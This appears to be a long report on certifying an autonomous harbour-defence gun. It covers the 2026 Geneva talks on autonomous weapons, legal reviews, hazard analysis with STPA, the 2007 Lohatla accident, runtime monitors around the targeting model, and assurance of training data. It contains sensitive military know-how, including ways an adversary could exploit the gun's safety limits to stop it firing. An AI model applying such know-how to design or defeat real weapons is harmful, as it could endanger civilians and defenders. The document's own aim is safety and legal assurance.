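Under the draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Retraining the gun's model could easily have such an effect. Moving the buoys out by 500 metres would not change the gun, but it would expose it to different traffic, so a cautious navy would consult the lawyers about that too.

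Reviewers also have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. In September 2026 the same experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari explains the difference in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the earlier wording would have excluded the station. Sari thinks the new wording might bring sensors and software under Article 36 merely because they could contribute to targeting, and says it is unclear whether governments intended this. If the harbour gun used the port's civilian radar, its reviewers would be wise to examine the radar either way, because a fault there could change what the gun fires at.

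The gun would meet the description even though it attacks only empty boats, because it can kill people. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that whether a system meets the description depends on what it is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished a particular group of targets that the attackers have identified, such as one enemy formation, from a class within which the system makes its own choice. "Fast uncrewed boats" is a class of this kind.

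### Lawful but unsafe, or reliable but unlawful

The law of armed conflict does little to protect a navy's sailors from their own equipment. A gun whose ammunition sometimes explodes in the barrel might therefore pass its legal review but fail its safety case. The law also permits an attack that will kill some civilians if the expected harm is not excessive. A duty holder may still have to reduce that risk, because ALARP applies even to harm the law would allow.

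Now suppose a different weapon is designed to attack men carrying rifles and always identifies them correctly. An army uses it in hills where shepherds carry rifles to protect their flocks, and it kills shepherds. More testing would only confirm that the weapon meets its specification. The fault is in the target description, so lawyers need to examine the description as well as how accurately the weapon follows it.

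A weapon that is lawful in wartime can also be unlawful in peacetime. The law of armed conflict applies only during an armed conflict, so a navy guarding its harbour outside one must follow human rights law, which is much stricter about lethal force. An Article 36 review covers all the international law that binds the state, so it should establish whether the gun may operate in peacetime.

### Is existing law enough?

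Several military powers argue that the existing rules are sufficient. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, says the United States largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with existing law. Russia argued in Geneva that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

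Good arguments support this view. The targeting rules do not depend on any particular technology, and a rigorous reviewer could already reject the rifle detector for use in those hills. Existing law was also enough to identify the gaps in the harbour gun's limits. A treaty with detailed technical definitions might be outdated within a few years.

But the argument depends on reviews being rigorous, and outsiders usually can't check whether they are. Article 36 prescribes no procedure or standard of evidence, and does not require states to publish their findings. Two navies could review the same gun and reach opposite conclusions without anyone learning why. Some states also dispute how far the duty extends. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, told the expert group in September that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It also denied that references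 to human judgement and control created any standard beyond existing law.

JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that most governments at the conference took the opposite view, that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. It also reports that the United Nations and the ICRC want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. The ICRC (2026) would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. This would probably still let the harbour gun fire at purpose-built explosive boats. A fishing boat that the enemy had fitted with explosives and a remote control is harder to classify, because it is arguably military only through its use.

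Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people argue that machines cannot judge surrender or intent well enough, though that might eventually change as machines improve. They also argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it judges. An ICRC expert objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Testing cannot resolve that objection, and a certifier has no authority to settle it. A rigorous review under existing law is probably enough for a gun that attacks empty boats in a marked zone. It is a much weaker safeguard for a munition that hunts armed men in a town, because neither tests nor operating limits can settle the judgements that matter most there.

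### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty framework that also contains the ban on blinding lasers. It has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the experts' September report understated their progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In October, 50 states, including France and Germany but not Britain, called for the November conference to start those negotiations and proposed 25 days of talks in 2027.

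The conference ran past its deadline into Saturday morning. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text was cut back. At about two o'clock, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

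The expert group now has a mandate to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Governments did not decide whether it will be binding or what it will prohibit. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed treaty negotiations, and its ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

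The decision did not change the law that applies to the harbour gun, and certifiers cannot expect an international standard of evidence for legal reviews before 2028, if one comes at all. The experts' December 2025 draft is not binding but is useful as a checklist. Under it, states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission through learning in service. The gun's certificate already restricts its targets and area and requires a frozen model. It limits how many hostile craft may be in the zone at once, but not how many the gun may engage in total or how long it may run after an officer switches it on. An alert could last for weeks, but the officer's knowledge of the ferries, the fishing fleet and the enemy might be out of date by the next morning. The certificate should require an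 officer to renew the decision to switch the gun on at least once every watch, and after each engagement.

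## Finding how the weapon could fire wrongly, and limiting it

An officer who must decide again each watch whether to switch on the harbour gun needs to know how the gun could go wrong, and so does the duty holder who accepts the risk. Engineers find out through hazard analysis. They start from the harm they want to avoid, work back to its possible causes, and then change the design so that each cause is less likely or does less damage.

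### Hazard logs and bow ties

Naval engineers record this work in a hazard log. Baker and Balfour describe how a panel of qualified people reviews a system and lists every credible event that could harm people, equipment or the environment. The panel grades each possible accident on a standard matrix and deals with the highest risks first.

The panel can draw each entry as a bow-tie diagram. The hazard, a dangerous situation that has not yet hurt anyone, goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and the accidents it could lead to on the right. Safeguards on the left stop a cause from producing the hazard, and mitigations on the right make an accident less likely or less severe.

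For the harbour gun, one hazard might be "the gun is tracking a harmless craft and is free to fire". This could happen if spray hides the rider of a jet ski, or if technicians put the radar back slightly out of line after a repair. The rule that the radar and camera must agree guards against the first cause, and an alignment check guards against the second. The right side of the diagram shows the possible outcomes, such as the rounds hitting the jet ski, or missing it and hitting a ferry. The diagram makes it easy to see which causes have no safeguard, or only one.

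Baker and Balfour found that many hazards need a fresh review for every degree of autonomy. On APAC24, the people at risk changed when the crew left. On the harbour gun, the safeguards change too, because a sentry's training helps to protect yachts only when the sentry aims the gun. A single log for both modes could list the training as a safeguard without showing that it works in only one of them. The gun therefore needs a separate log for each mode, with entries for switching between modes and for the first shots after a repair.

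### The South African accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007, a South African air defence battery was training with eight 35-millimetre guns at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition. The guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung left, towards the rest of the line, and fired a burst that killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen. The defence minister gave this account to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

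The gun had two modes. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrel within boundaries that the crew sets in advance. The battery was using manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrel and clamps it in position. A hazard log covering only electric mode would have included the computerised boundaries as a safeguard and omitted the clamp that the soldiers were relying on that day.

ITWeb reported soon afterwards that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch. The board of inquiry instead found a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests.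 *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the police investigation also ruled out software and human negligence.

It is less clear why nothing else stopped the barrel. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which physically limit how far the gun can turn, seemed to be missing. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, later asked about similar safety pins. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, the full report was complete by then, but the government had not published it. The public findings do not establish whether the repair contributed. Accounts of the burst also differ, with Lekota's written statement giving 15 to 20 shots in under a second and Engelbrecht reporting eight shells in two seconds.

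The accident is therefore not evidence that software chose to fire at people, but it does show how little time there is to react when an automated gun moves without a command. The harbour gun's certificate requires it to stop firing within one second of a fault. By the minister's account, that would have been too slow to save anyone at Lohatla. Steel stops that keep the barrel from pointing at the ferry route would be better, because they work even if a pin, a motor or the software fails. The navy's contract should also require the manufacturer to report failures from all other customers, so that the panel can add them to the hazard log.

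### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A panel that looks for broken parts, such as a sheared pin, could easily miss an accident in which every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from naval aviation. During a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody involved knew that it could do this.

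System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them. For the harbour gun, one hazard is that rounds travel towards people the certificate protects, and another is that a hostile boat comes within 300 metres.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what carries them out, and what information comes back. The officer switches on the gun, its software commands the trigger and the motors, and the radar and camera report what happens.
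3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, and what could make the hardware ignore a safe one or act without one. A barrel that swings when nobody has told it to belongs here.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They wrote the handbook to promote the method's use, so the claim needs outside support. The Department of Defense describes one relevant case, in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after the aircraft had been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some of the issues concerned unclear rules for handing control between the software and a person.

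STPA's results depend heavily on who does the analysis, and the method does not directly produce probabilities. It can show that the harbour gun might fire at a kayak, but not whether it would do so once in 100,000 visits. A certifier needs STPA to decide what to measure, and tests to measure it.

### The harbour gun's fire command

According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in only four ways. For the gun's "fire" command, they could look like this:

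| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement for the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | It fires at one of the navy's own uncrewed boats, which is coming home at 32 knots | Do not fire at friendly craft |
| Not given when it should be | It holds fire while a hostile boat crosses the whole zone | Fire, or alert the sentries while they still have time to act |
| Given too early or too late | It opens fire at 350 metres, less than three seconds before the boat reaches the 300-metre line | Open fire early enough to stop the boat by 300 metres |
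| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps firing at a burning wreck as a rescue boat approaches | Cease fire when the target stops or the line of fire is no longer clear |

Each example describes the actual situation, not what the software has concluded about it. "The gun fires when it mistakes a friendly boat for a hostile one" would be a poor entry because it assumes one cause before anyone has looked for others. Analysts must keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might fail.

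The errors in the last two rows are particularly hard for a human supervisor to handle. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out wrong timing and wrong duration because AI and people can work at very different speeds. If the gun fires ten rounds a second and the supervisor takes two seconds to notice the rescue boat and press the stop button, the gun fires twenty more rounds in that time.

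### Why it might fire at a friendly boat

Suppose the navy also runs uncrewed patrol boats outside the harbour, programmed to return at full speed if they lose their radio link. An enemy jams the radio, and a patrol boat turns for home at 32 knots. The gun gets its orders through a cable, so the jamming does not affect it. It detects an uncrewed craft heading for the harbour at more than 30 knots, which its certificate allows it to attack, and destroys the patrol boat.

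The mistake was that two design teams never compared their documents; neither machine has a fault. Leveson and Thomas describe a harmless case of the same kind. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. On a ferry, the ship's movement set off the devices, and nobody could drive the cars ashore.

The navy might give its patrol boats a radio beacon and program the gun to spare any craft that transmits the right code. The analysts then have to ask how the beacon could fail. The same jamming could block it. The gun could also misread its sensors and attribute the signal to a hostile boat travelling alongside. An enemy who copied the code could drive through the zone. The best safeguard may be a simpler change to the boats themselves. Limiting them to 20 knots when they return would keep them outside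 the target description without any signal.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, considers such interactions and argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between one part and the next. Its examples include the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of two space shuttles. These were not autonomous weapons, so they can't show how often such weapons would have accidents. But the gun and the patrol boats have both features, and a gun with 34 seconds to stop a boat can't have much slack.

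UNIDIR also lists "flash war" among the possible causes of failure, in which two countries' autonomous systems might respond to each other so quickly that they exchange fire before either government understands why. A navy can analyse the gun together with its own patrol boats, but it usually cannot obtain the design of an enemy's system. It can still narrow the gun's target description and operating area so that fewer foreign actions can make the gun fire. Friendly forces need attention first because they are nearby every day, and American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

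### Why it might not fire at all

An ordinary breakdown could stop the weapon from firing and let a hostile boat reach the submarine. When Rheinmetall demonstrated its Skyranger 35 air defence turret to foreign delegations, the gun did not fire. According to Janes, a spokesperson blamed a defective pin in the gamepad that operates the turret.

An enemy could also use the gun's safety rules to stop it from firing. Its certificate requires it to cease fire if it loses its link to the control room, so if that link were a radio, an enemy could jam it. The gun also must not continue unaided when a fourth fast uncrewed craft enters the zone, so an enemy with three explosive boats could add a cheap empty one. And it may fire only if no other craft lies where a missed round could land, so an attacker could release a dozen empty dinghies upwind and wait for them to drift across the line of fire.

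Leveson and Thomas would have analysts look for tricks like these by asking how an adversary could forge, block, alter or intercept each signal. Analysts of the harbour gun should also ask how an adversary could exploit each operating limit, because every limit that protects fishermen also gives the enemy a way to stop the gun. That is not a reason to remove the limits, but the log should record what an attacker would have to do to trigger each one and who would defend the harbour once the gun had stopped.

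### A monitor between the model and the trigger

No analysis finds every cause, so the design also has to limit the damage from unforeseen ones. One way is to add a runtime monitor, a simple component that engineers build and verify by conventional methods. The Military Aviation Authority recommends such monitors to keep the overall behaviour of systems containing AI within bounds. The Department of Defense calls this approach runtime assurance and describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software.

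The architecture has a complex controller, a monitor and a safe fallback. The controller, which contains the trained model, selects a target and sends a request to fire. The monitor checks the request and the state of the gun against fixed rules. If both pass, the monitor sends the request to the trigger. If not, it substitutes the fallback, which for the gun means holding fire.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, a team led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, applied STPA to this architecture for a neural network that would fly an aircraft in formation with a piloted one. They note that conventional testing of an autonomous controller might require hundreds of billions of hours. In their design, the monitor prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence, a boundary on the map that software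 enforces. A second set of automatic cut-offs and a human safety pilot back up the monitor. The flight test was hypothetical, so the work provides safety requirements but no evidence of how well the monitor performs.

Hobbs and colleagues planned to use a filter, a type of monitor that changes a command as little as possible. If the controller requests a command *r*, the filter chooses the command *u* that minimises (*u* − *r*)² while satisfying every safety constraint. A filter would suit the motors that turn the harbour gun. Suppose the brakes can slow the barrel by 100 degrees per second, every second. The barrel can then stop within *d* degrees only if it is turning no faster than √(2 × 100 × *d*) degrees a second. This limit is 40 degrees a second when the barrel is eight degrees from the edge of its permitted arc, and falls to 20 when it is two degrees away. If the controller requests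 40 at that point, the filter allows only 20.

The filter has to consider speed as well as position, because a barrel inside the arc may already be moving too fast to stop before leaving it. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about an aircraft still at a safe distance from its leader but closing too quickly to avoid a collision.

A filter does not work for the trigger, because there is no slightly safer version of a shot. The trigger needs a switch. The monitor would close the firing circuit only while all six of these conditions hold:

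1. Angle sensors on the mount show that the barrel is within its permitted arc and elevation.
2. The officer's authorisation for this watch has not expired.
3. A signal from the control room has arrived within the last half second, and nobody has pressed a stop button.
4. The gun has fired fewer than 200 rounds since the officer last authorised it.
5. A conventional radar shows the target inside the zone and approaching at 30 knots or more.
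6. The visibility meter reads at least two kilometres.

Six yes-or-no conditions have 64 possible combinations, and only one permits fire. Engineers can test all 64, whereas they could never test every picture the trained model might receive. The circuit should also need power from the monitor to stay closed, so that the gun cannot fire if the monitor breaks down.

If any condition fails, the monitor should cut the trigger, then confirm that the gun has stopped firing, and only then turn the barrel to its safe bearing. If it turned the barrel too early, it could sweep a firing gun across the harbour, which is roughly what happened at Lohatla. The trigger should stay off until an officer resets it. Otherwise, a fault that came and went could let the gun fire in short bursts.

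A separate monitor also helps against hackers. Baker and Balfour report that certifiers want evidence that an uncrewed vessel can be "rendered harmless" after a hostile takeover that its owners cannot reverse. A hacker who took over the gun's main computer still could not fire outside the arc if the monitor ran on its own hardware with no network connection. The monitor also needs its own tests.

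### What the monitor cannot check

A monitor can use simple sensors and a clock to check where the barrel is pointing, how many rounds the gun has fired and how much time has passed, but it cannot check whether a boat is hostile with the same simple equipment. It would have to recognise the type of boat and whether anyone is aboard, which would depend on the same camera and the same uncertain interpretation as the controller. A second trained model might catch some of the first model's mistakes, but the monitor would no longer be simple, and both models might miss a rider hidden by spray.

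The line of fire can only be partly checked. Engineers can set the permitted arc to account for the far shore, which is fixed, but kayaks and swimmers move, and a conventional radar may not detect them. The Department of Defense warns that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

The monitor can still reduce the number of craft that the model has to judge correctly. Suppose that only 100 of the 2,000 harmless craft that enter the zone each year approach at 30 knots or more. If the speed check always works, it stops the gun from firing on the other 1,900, even when the model mistakes one for a target. The certificate allows the gun to fire on 1 in 100,000 harmless craft, or 0.02 a year. The model can therefore make a mistake with 1 in 5,000 of the fast craft and still meet that limit. But the fast craft are mostly jet skis and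 speedboats, which look much more like targets than a fishing boat does. A good result on all 2,000 craft would be weak evidence of how the model handles the fast ones, so testers have to measure its errors on those separately.

The other limits reduce the harm from a mistake without making it less likely. If the gun fires at a jet ski inside the zone, the arc limit protects the ferry and the ammunition limit caps the length of the burst, but the first few rounds may still kill the rider.

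### When holding fire costs lives

Suppose the monitor wrongly blocks the gun in 1 of every 50 attacks, perhaps because of a dirty visibility meter. With two hostile boats a year, one more boat would get through every 25 years. If it killed ten sailors, that would average 0.4 deaths a year. The certificate allows one wrongful engagement every 50 years, with two deaths each, which averages 0.04 deaths a year. On these invented figures, the monitor's false alarms would cause ten times as many deaths as the gun's permitted mistakes. The certificate also allows 1 in 20 boats to get through, and the false alarms would use up two-fifths of that allowance. The certifier should therefore limit how often the monitor blocks a justified shot, as well as how often it allows a wrong one.

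Civil aviation has already had this problem. Thrust reversers help slow an aircraft after it lands but are dangerous in the air, so the software prevents pilots from using them until it detects that the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway, where the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning as the software required. The software blocked the reversers, as its designers had specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

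For the harbour gun, the sentries are part of the safe state. If they stopped three boats out of four, as they did before the gun arrived, the monitor's false alarms would cause 0.1 deaths a year instead of 0.4. But if the monitor blocks the gun when a boat is 600 metres away, the sentries have less than 15 seconds before the boat reaches the 300-metre line. They would do worse than before unless they were already at their guns and watching the same boat.

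The right fallback also depends on why the monitor intervened:

| Reason | Fallback | Who can restore fire |
|---|---|---|
| The barrel is outside its arc | Cut the trigger | Nobody, until technicians have found the fault |
| Someone has pressed stop | Cut the trigger | The officer, once the reason has gone |
| The control room link has failed | Pass control to a supervisor at the gun, and cut the trigger if that person does not respond within a second | The supervisor at the gun |
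| The gun has used its ammunition limit | Cut the trigger and alert the officer | The officer, who can authorise more rounds |
| Visibility is too low | Cut the trigger and hand over to the sentries | Nobody, until visibility improves |

The first row is the strictest because people outside the zone gain nothing from the gun and should not bear a greater risk so that it can keep firing. The third row changes the certificate, which now requires the gun to cease fire whenever it loses contact with the control room. With the change, a person could still stop the gun, but an enemy would gain less from jamming. The third condition in the monitor's list would then have to accept a signal from either place.

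Holding fire is not enough to make some weapons safe. A munition that loses its link while circling a town cannot stay in the air forever. It might fly to an empty area and crash, or blow itself up, and either could hurt someone below. If its operators want it to fly to the sea, it must always keep enough fuel in reserve to get there, so its monitor has to turn it toward the sea before its fuel drops below that reserve. The certificate should specify the reserve and where the munition will come down, because it may be impossible to choose either after launch.

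## Evidence about the trained model and its data

The runtime monitor can keep the harbour gun from firing outside its arc, but only the trained model can classify a boat as occupied or unoccupied. The duty holder needs evidence about that classification, and the usual software certification provides very little.

To certify conventional software, engineers break each high-level requirement, such as "the barrel stays within its arc", into low-level requirements, each precise enough to implement in a few lines of code. A reviewer can then trace any line to the requirement it serves and the test that shows it works.

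Developers of machine-learning systems supply examples in place of detailed requirements, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They would train a model to "recognise a boat with nobody aboard" by giving it labelled pictures, and the code that runs the model would pass review just as easily if the labels were wrong.

The Military Aviation Authority warns that this difference may create risks that are hard to quantify. It also says that testing cannot replace sound development, because nobody can test every foreseeable condition. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the data and what the developers did with them. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* defines software to include "all relevant data", so an assessor can reasonably expect a supplier to control its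 training images as strictly as its code.

### The AMLAS method

Engineers at the University of York developed a method for producing this evidence, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages that run alongside the model's development and end in a safety case for the model. The Military Aviation Authority lists AMLAS among the guidance that applicants can use. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car that brakes for pedestrians, the process yields 34 pieces of evidence. An assessor could start with these:

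| Stage | Main documents | Signs of a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the weapon needs from the model, and where the weapon will work | It describes the model without the weapon around it |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the model, and a check that they match the scope | It has one overall accuracy figure |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, the reasons for them, a log of how the team collected the data, and the results of checking them | It gives a total number of pictures and admits no gaps |
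| 4. Training | A development log and internal test results | It covers only the winning model |
| 5. Verification | Results on new data, and a log of how testers kept those data from the developers | The test pictures resemble the training pictures |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about the final hardware, and tests on it | The tests ran on the developers' own computers |

The monitor's speed check leaves the harbour gun's model about 100 fast harmless craft a year to judge, and the model may be wrong about 1 in 5,000 of them. The scope document should state that figure and say that it depends on the speed check. Hawkins and colleagues let developers set lower requirements for a model when a conventional component or a person backs it up. An assessor should therefore check for a scope document that relies on a supervisor without showing that the supervisor has time to act.

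At the second stage, developers turn the figure into something they can measure on pictures. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) showed that a system judging ten pictures a second would have to be right 99.999997 per cent of the time to meet aviation's least demanding target, one failure in a thousand hours. The best image classifiers of the time were wrong more than once in 100 pictures.

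That calculation treats every wrong picture as a failure, which is too strict for a gun that can wait for several pictures. Suppose the gun may fire only after the model has found nobody aboard in ten pictures in a row. If the model misses the driver in 1 picture in 10, and its misses are independent, the chance of missing him in all ten is 1 in 10 billion. But a tarpaulin that hides the driver in the first picture will probably hide him in the other nine, so the real chance could be close to 1 in 10. The assessor should ask for the error rate per craft, because the rate per picture can make a dangerous model look excellent.

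In their worked example on road signs, Paterson and colleagues combine missed, false and misplaced detections into one score that must reach 0.90. They expect developers to show that this score satisfies each safety requirement. For a gun, keeping separate figures for each type of error is simpler and safer.

### Data for the harbour gun

The data requirements replace the missing specification, so this stage deserves most of an assessor's time. Hawkins and colleagues judge data by relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

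Pictures are relevant if they resemble those the gun's camera will take. The camera stands on the shore a few metres above the water, so drone footage of the same boats from overhead would be of little use.

Complete data cover everything that can vary within the operating limits:

| Subject | What the pictures must include |
|---|---|
| Craft | Every known type of explosive boat, the navy's own uncrewed boats, jet skis, speedboats, fishing boats, yachts and kayaks |
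| Light | Full sun, low sun behind the craft, dusk, and floodlights at night |
| Weather | Clear and calm, rain, haze down to 2 km, and waves of nearly 1 m |
| Concealment | Nothing hidden, spray over the rider, a driver lying down, a driver under a tarpaulin, and a dummy at the wheel |

With twelve kinds of craft and three distances, there are 12 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 2,880 combinations. A few make no sense, such as a kayak with a dummy at the wheel, but most could occur. At 100 pictures each, the navy would need 288,000. They would have to come from many different boats and days, since 100 pictures of one boat on one pass provide little more information than one picture. A good data document lists the combinations with too few pictures. The navy then has to fill each gap, explain why it is harmless, or exclude those conditions from the certificate.

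Data accuracy mostly concerns the labels. The best way to establish whether someone was aboard is for the navy to film boats it has crewed itself and record who was in each. For other footage, people have to judge from the picture, and how they settle disagreements affects how accurate the labels are. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which three specialists labelled the scans first by majority vote and then by discussing cases until they agreed. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the second set of labels.

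Some pictures do not show everything that was there. A tarpaulin with a driver underneath may look exactly like one without, and the gun should hold fire in both cases. Each picture therefore needs one label for what was there and another for what a careful viewer could tell from it. Sailors who know small boats should do the labelling, and people outside the supplier's team should check it. If the supplier labels its own pictures, its mistakes will appear in both the training data and the test, so the test will not reveal them.

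Balanced data include enough examples of whatever is rare. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure that was trained on data in which 93.6 per cent of the patients were men. An equivalent data set for a harbour would contain thousands of examples of yachts in July and a handful of jet skis in January.

### When there are no wartime data

A navy at peace has hardly any pictures of explosive boats attacking a harbour. Ukraine has real battlefield data, and its defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that they were being used to train targeting models, according to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep. But those models detect targets on the ground and in the air, so even if Ukraine shared the data, they would not help much with boats.

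The navy could build replicas and drive them toward the camera by remote control. It could also add simulated pictures, but someone must then show that the differences between simulation and reality don't matter. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to record and justify every such compromise. For the gun, simulated rain on a real picture of a boat is easier to justify than a wholly simulated boat.

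The shortage is less of a problem for harmless craft, which pass the harbour every day, so the navy can collect as many pictures of them as it likes before any war. The evidence that the gun spares fishermen can therefore be much better than the evidence that it stops 19 hostile boats in 20. But in war, civilian boats may sail without lights or carry people fleeing the fighting, and the navy would have to stage those scenes as well.

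### Training, verification and deployment

Developers usually train many candidate models and keep the best. If they try 200 and choose the one with the highest test score, part of that score will be luck. The development log should show how many they tried and why they rejected the others.

Independent testers verify the model on pictures that the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues insist on this secrecy because developers can always fix a failure on one picture without fixing the general problem. The testers should also try to make the model fail. Ordinary data rarely combine low sun, heavy spray and a driver lying down, so the verification set should contain many such cases.

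Mathematical proof can add a little evidence. Engineers can sometimes prove that a model's answer about a given picture will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof reveals little about how well the model works in rain. Paterson and colleagues add that the techniques do not yet work on the large networks in many industrial products.

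In the last stage, testers check the model on the real equipment. They have to repeat the verification tests there because a small computer inside the gun may store the model's numbers less precisely than the developers' machines did, which can change the model's outputs.

Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has been used in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These uses show that people can follow the method, but there is much less evidence that it makes the resulting models safer. They also acknowledge open questions about how to set precise targets for a model and how to justify the data on safety grounds. An AMLAS safety case is still the best basis for an assessor's questions, because it shows which claims lack evidence.

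### Craft the model has not learned

Something unfamiliar will eventually enter the zone, however good the data is. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested six models on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They trained the models on one collection of images and tested them on another from a different satellite.

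One model identified 64.5 per cent of the ships in the new collection correctly, because it labelled nearly everything a cargo ship and about 64 per cent of the ships were cargo ships. It recognised 99.8 per cent of the cargo ships, 0.3 per cent of the fishing vessels and none of the tankers. Its average accuracy over the three types was 33.3 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve.

Awais and colleagues started from general models for satellite images and trained only a small final part, so a purpose-built military system might do much better. But any system tested on a harbour full of yachts could have high overall accuracy while failing on every jet ski, and a single accuracy figure from the gun's supplier would not reveal this.

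One remedy is an alarm that makes the gun hold fire when an image looks unlike those in the model's training data. One of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) objectives for autonomous systems is that they tolerate inputs inconsistent with their training. Lohn noted that detecting such inputs helps most when a system has a safe state to fall back on, as the gun does, but reveals little about how the model will behave.

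The alarm may also go off when the model is right. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), researchers trained fifty models on radar images of military vehicles. On average, the models classified two further sets of images very well. But when four of the models were tested for detecting unfamiliar images, one flagged up to 94 per cent of one set and another flagged about half of it. An alarm like that would leave the harbour undefended most of the time. Testers should measure how often the alarm stops a justified shot, as they do for the monitor.

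### Confidence scores

Models usually attach a confidence score to each answer, such as "uncrewed, 99 per cent". Letting the gun fire only above a certain score may not prevent errors on unfamiliar ships, because a model can give those ships high scores too. Awais and colleagues tested whether scores of this kind reveal unfamiliar ships. They left one type of ship out of the training, then compared the models' scores for that type with their scores for familiar ships. A score that carried no information would be lower for the unfamiliar ship in half of the comparisons. For tankers in one collection, even the best model's score was lower for the unfamiliar ship only 42.5 per cent of the time, so the model tended to be more confident about tankers than about the ships it was trained on.

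A different score, based on how far an image was from the training examples, got 87.9 per cent on the same task. For tankers in the other collection, it got 48 per cent, slightly worse than chance. A supplier who has tested such a score on one kind of unfamiliar boat therefore has little evidence of how well it will work on another.

Scores can mislead about familiar craft too. Scores are calibrated if, for example, answers marked 99 per cent are right 99 times in 100. Testers can check this by grouping the test pictures by score and counting the mistakes in each group, but the result holds only for a similar mix of craft.

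If half the craft in the test were hostile, a calibrated score of 99 per cent would mean that such a picture is 99 times as likely to come from a hostile boat as from a harmless one. In the real harbour, harmless craft outnumber hostile ones by 1,000 to 1, so the odds that a boat with this score is hostile are 99 to 1,000, a chance of about 9 per cent. Among fast craft only, where harmless ones outnumber hostile ones by 50 to 1, the chance is about 66 per cent. Balanced data help the model learn what rare boats look like, but they also inflate its confidence unless developers correct the scores for real traffic.

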